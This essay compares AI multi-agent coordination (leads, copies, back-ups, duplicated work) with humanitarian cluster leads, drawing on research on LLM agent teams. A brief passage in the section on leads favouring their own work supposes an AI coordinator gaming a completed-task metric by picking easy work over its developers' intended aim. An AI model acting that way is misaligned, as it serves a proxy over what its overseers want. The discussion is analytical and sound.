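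Researchers already compare AI agents with human organizations. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, borrow ideas from management research, such as the limit on how many people one manager can supervise. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that failures among AI agents often mirror those of human teams and can be more common. The comparison with humanitarian clusters specifically is an inference from two separate bodies of evidence, and the AI experiments were not designed to test it.

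### Which reasons for a lead would remain

Limits on information should matter less for AI agents than for human coordinators. An AI agent can read every table of who does what and where within seconds, and it does not leave the country every few weeks with the cluster's files, as some coordinators in Myanmar did. But a language model can take in only so much text at once. In the research tool described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent divides a question among helper agents and saves its plan in a separate memory, because the model loses text beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that agents who divide a job must compress what they know into messages, and lose some of it. Each agent in a large operation would therefore still know only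 part of what was happening.

Specialization is a weaker reason to appoint a lead among AI agents than among humanitarian agencies, because copies of one model have the same skills. Nobody would have to decide years ahead which copies should train as camp managers, since any copy could be given the manual when it is needed. But someone still has to pay for pumps and warehouses before a flood. If many agents can place the order and none is assigned to do it, they may buy far too many pumps or none.

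That leaves the need to settle who does what, and copies make it harder to meet.

### Copies that all go to the same camp

In the example of the two camps, human agencies could use a difference in name or size to split up. Two copies of one model with the same instructions and information have no such difference to use. If the model always gives the same answer, both copies go to camp A and nobody serves camp B. If its answers vary at random, the copies reach at most 1,225 of the 1,600 people on average.

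Whoever starts the copies can solve this by numbering them and adding a rule that copy 1 takes the largest camp and copy 2 the next largest, so that they serve all 1,600 people every time. The number doesn't help without the rule, as an experiment in *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows. Two copies of a model had ten turns to collect eight coloured balls. On each turn, both chose a ball at the same time without exchanging messages, and they got their balls only if they had chosen different ones. At the setting that makes a model's answers least random, the copies never finished a game. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the labels did not specify which balls each copy should take.

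Asking each copy to predict the other's move worked better but was not reliable. The predictions were right more than 90 per cent of the time in games where both copies had to choose the same ball, but only about 30 per cent of the time where they had to choose different ones. Yuan and colleagues then had each copy use the information both could see to divide the work for the whole team, and take the part that went with its label. This raised the success rate from 71.1 to 99.6 per cent across all their games, including those in which the copies had to match. Similarly, in relief work, naming UNICEF the lead for water did not settle where each NGO should send its trucks.

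Random choice works less well as the number of agents grows. Yuan and colleagues prove that if N copies choose independently, with the same probabilities, among K targets, the chance that they all choose different ones is at most (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K)…(1 − (N − 1)/K). For two copies and two camps, this limit is one half. For ten copies and ten camps, it is 0.036 per cent, or about one in 2,800. If each copy is equally likely to choose any of the ten camps, an average of 3.5 camps get nobody.

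A second attempt may not help, because copies that reason alike also correct themselves in the same way. If two copies both choose A, both may notice the duplication and move to B. *LoopBench* (2025) tests whether agents arranged in a ring can choose a different colour from their neighbours. It excludes simple deterministic rules from its comparison because they provably fail at this task.

Newer models may coordinate better in pairs. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, ran about 53,000 games with 13 models. Agents played once, without messages, knowing only that the others were running the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint result to +1 for the best, with 0 as a benchmark for players who cannot coordinate. In games where both players gained by choosing differently, several small models that anyone can download scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna,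 one of two larger commercial models in the study, scored at least 0.86.

That score is puzzling, because two copies with identical probabilities cannot split between two options more than half the time. Something must have differed between these copies. Sinishaw and colleagues call them "Players 1 and 2", which would be enough to distinguish them if the model saw the numbers, but they also write that the agents had no player index to break the tie. They did not test the two commercial models in larger teams because of the cost. Most of the downloadable models scored below the benchmark in team games where each agent had three options.

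Numbered copies with a shared rule need no lead, provided they all see the same list. Suppose there are five camps, A to E from largest to smallest, and each copy goes to the camp that matches its number on the list. If copy 4's list leaves out camp B, camp E is fourth on that list, so copies 4 and 5 both go to E and nobody goes to D. Somebody has to keep the list correct, and this was among the more useful things cluster leads did.

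### When a coordinator helped and when it hurt

Anthropic's research tool has a coordinator that assigns tasks as they come up. The system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 models as helpers, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's own test. It did especially well on questions with many independent parts, such as naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone accounted for 80 per cent of the differences in performance. Some of the gain therefore probably came from using nearly four times as many tokens and would have appeared without a lead.

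Having a lead did not by itself prevent duplication. In early versions, the lead gave brief instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage." One helper looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then taught the lead to give each helper an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. The company does not report how often duplication happened before or after this change.

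Kim and colleagues tried to control for the amount of computing used. They gave a single agent and four kinds of team the same tools and instructions and a matched amount of computing, and ran 260 combinations of model, team and task. In one kind of team, a coordinator divided and checked the work, and in another, the agents conferred as equals. The table gives the average share of tasks that each completed.

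| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team of equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

Financial analysis divides easily among agents. One could read the news, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could study its operations, while a coordinator combined the findings. In Minecraft planning, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. When a coordinator divided the same task, it assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall, so two of the three did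 nothing useful. Country teams similarly activated clusters for sectors that had no gap.

On a sixth set of tasks, administering computers by typing commands, a coordinator lowered success from 34 to 28 per cent. Averaged over all the tasks, teams did no better than single agents. The most robust finding was that extra agents help less where one agent already does well. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to hurt once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. The newest models in the study date from 2025. Stronger models would pass that point on more of these tasks, so a coordinator would help less, though developers would also give them harder tasks.

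The figures for individual tasks are uncertain. For fixing software and administering computers, each combination was tested on only 20 tasks, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. But the large differences in finance and planning are unlikely to be noise, and they go in opposite directions.

When coordinating ten agents takes too many resources, a developer can use one instead. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. Aid organizations don't have this option, because none of them could run the whole response to a tsunami alone. The case for assigning a lead therefore applies to AI agents only when there is a reason to use many of them.

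### Whether anyone counted duplicated or dropped work

Software can record every step AI agents take, so gaps and duplication should be easier to count among them than among aid agencies in a flooded district, but the counts so far are poor.

Kim and colleagues report a "redundancy" of 0.41 for teams with a coordinator, 0.48 for agents who worked separately and 0.50 for teams of equals. They define it in one place as the similarity of the agents' outputs and in another as the share of subtasks that several agents performed. These measures can differ a lot, since reports on two camps may read alike even though neither duplicates the other. If the figures measure repeated subtasks, a coordinator removed only a modest part of the duplication.

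They also counted coordination failures, which include conflicts over who does which task. The rate was 1.8 per cent with a coordinator, 3.2 per cent among equals and 12.4 per cent in teams that had a coordinator and also conferred among themselves. Chad had a comparable problem when clusters and older sector groups ran side by side. The rate was zero for agents that worked separately, but only because they had no coordination that could fail, so two of them could do the same job without adding to the count.

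Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records of runs in seven systems built from older models and sorted the failures into 14 types. The most common, at 15.7 per cent, was repeating a step, which includes an agent redoing finished work. They class this as a fault in a system's design rather than as duplication, and suspect that better models alone will not fix such failures.

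None of these studies reports how often a necessary task went undone because every agent left it to another. The evidence on AI agents is therefore weakest on the kind of gap that the IASC created clusters to close.

### Answering for an outcome

The first lesson from the clusters is to make somebody answerable for a result. The IASC retreated from this in 2006 because a lead cannot command other organizations. That reason doesn't apply to an AI coordinator whose helpers follow its instructions. It can be responsible for getting everyone in a district 15 litres of water a day, and it should keep checking until they have it. Anthropic's lead agent has a limited version of this responsibility. It reads what the helpers found, decides whether that is enough, and starts more helpers if not.

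Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should hand over a task only if someone can check the result precisely, and break down any task too vague to check. This rule would suit water supply, which can be measured in litres, better than protection, because nobody can easily verify that a girl feels safe on the path to the latrines. Work that is hard to verify might end up with no agent.

Accountability also works differently for software. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that human operators take care partly because they know their actions can affect their own future. When an AI system causes harm, the response happens outside the process that chose the action. Deterrence matters less if the agents are beneficent. A known lead still helps in other ways, because people know where to complain and one agent has the job of noticing problems.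 But a person or company would still have to answer for the system.

### Back-ups and shared faults

The IASC named no back-up for a lead that fails. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents agree on one in advance, with a deadline after which the task and the payment pass automatically to the back-up. The handover would then not depend on the lead admitting that it could not act, as it did in the clusters, where others did not know to step in until the lead said so.

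A copy of an agent makes a poor back-up, however. Suppose an agent and its back-up each fail at a task 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in 1 per cent of cases. If half of each agent's failures come from a shared fault, both fail in about 5 per cent. If they are identical, receive the same information and always give the same answer, the back-up adds nothing and both fail in 10 per cent.

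Tomašev and colleagues warn that too little diversity among agents makes them fail together. But in a web-browsing test by Kim and colleagues, teams that mixed different models under a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Yuan and colleagues note that agents that reason alike more easily arrive at the same division of labour, while agents with different styles may settle on different ones.

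A reasonable but untested compromise is to use similar agents for the main work and a different model, or a person, as the back-up. Yuan and colleagues cite several studies in which separate models gave strikingly similar answers, so a back-up model may differ less from the main agents than expected.

### Reassigning work when negotiation is fast

In a 30-day emergency where agencies would need three days of talks to choose a lead, a rigid standing assignment was the better choice only if it named the wrong lead less than about 27 per cent of the time. If AI agents could choose a lead in an hour, the limit would fall to about 0.4 per cent, so for long tasks they should nearly always choose one afresh.

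The limit depends on how long the negotiation takes compared with the task. If agents spend three seconds negotiating over a job that lasts 30 seconds, the limit is back at 27 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues exempt short, routine, low-stakes tasks from their procedures because the effort of arranging them could exceed their value.

Conferring also adds more work for AI agents than it might seem. Kim and colleagues counted turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response, and found that a single agent needed 7.2 on average, a team of equals 26.1 and a team with a coordinator 27.7. Roughly three-quarters of the teams' turns were therefore extra. Regular attenders of cluster meetings estimated that coordination took about a quarter of their time, though the two figures measure different things.

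Reassignment should still be much easier among AI agents than in the clusters, where evaluators found no agency that had lost a lead for poor performance. Tomašev and colleagues would let a delegating agent replace one that overspends, fails a check or stops responding, even halfway through a task. Where a mistake cannot be undone and the stakes are high, they would stop the work or refer it to a human. They also warn that a task could pass back and forth between two barely qualified agents, and suggest waiting periods or higher fees for frequent changes. For a similar reason, Goodin kept reassignment out of the rescue itself.

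People organizing AI agents would still have to decide who judges the lead agent. Copies of that agent would have no jobs or budgets to protect, but they may overlook the same mistakes it does.

### Leads that favour their own work

UNICEF can gain from ranking its own pumping station above an NGO's water trucks. An AI coordinator that shares the common aim and raises no money has no such incentive, so this conflict of interest should largely disappear. A milder form could survive if developers judge the coordinator on completed tasks. It would then have reason to choose the town over the far bank of the river, whatever aim they meant it to have. Tomašev and colleagues similarly observe that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks.

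The simplest check is to separate coordinating from doing the work, which is awkward for aid agencies but may be less so for AI agents. On the web-browsing test, teams with strong helpers and a weaker coordinator beat teams with the reverse, for all three companies' models. So the agent that assigns the work need not be the one that would do it best, at least on that kind of task. A separate agent, preferably built on a different model, could review a sample of the coordinator's decisions and look for needs the coordinator never listed.

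### Copying on demand

An AI coordinator can also act as provider of last resort in a way no cluster lead could. If every agent is busy, it can start another, as long as someone pays for the computing. This removes staff shortages for reading, planning and writing, but extra agents don't help when the problem is a shortage of trucks or a closed bridge.

Agents are easy to copy, so they can crowd each other like the rescuers on Goodin's beach. Early versions of Anthropic's tool sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple question. The company now instructs the lead to use one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. Kim and colleagues tested teams of one to nine agents and found that adding agents eventually stopped helping. One model did best with seven agents, and a stronger one did best with fewer when its copies worked as equals.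 *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists redundant output, limited diversity and growing coordination overhead as explanations that researchers have given for such limits.

Copying an agent also makes it unclear who is responsible for what. If the agent responsible for camp A copies itself, both agents may believe they are responsible for the camp, or each may leave it to the other. The clusters don't have this problem because an agency such as UNICEF cannot be copied. An AI system would need a rule that a copy has no responsibilities until someone gives it a number and a task.

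### One owner or several

A company that runs all the agents can order any agent to take on a task, cut that agent's computing budget or switch it off. The Emergency Relief Coordinator has no such power over aid agencies. The company is more like a single aid agency than a cluster, so management research is probably a better guide to organizing its agents. Under central control, however, everything stops if the coordinator fails. Tomašev and colleagues also expect a single coordinator to become a bottleneck as the number of agents grows.

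The clusters more closely resemble groups of AI agents that belong to several owners. Each agent has its own information and instructions, and even benevolent owners may rank good aims differently, like Kavka's morally perfect people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the failures of such teams with those that Cemri and colleagues found in teams sharing one coordinator and one workspace. Some failures are worse in teams with several owners, and some arise only when the agents have separate owners or private information. An act can also be loyal to one owner and fail another. For example, an agent working for the ICRC might rightly refuse to tell a UN agency's agent what it had learned about a massacre.

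Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a central register of AI agents could grow large enough. They prefer markets in which one agent advertises a task and others bid for it. Bidding would save the agents many meetings and settle which of several able agents does an advertised job. But a market assigns only the work that somebody posts and pays for. Some agent would still need the task of noticing that nobody had posted a job to help the 8,000 people on the far bank.
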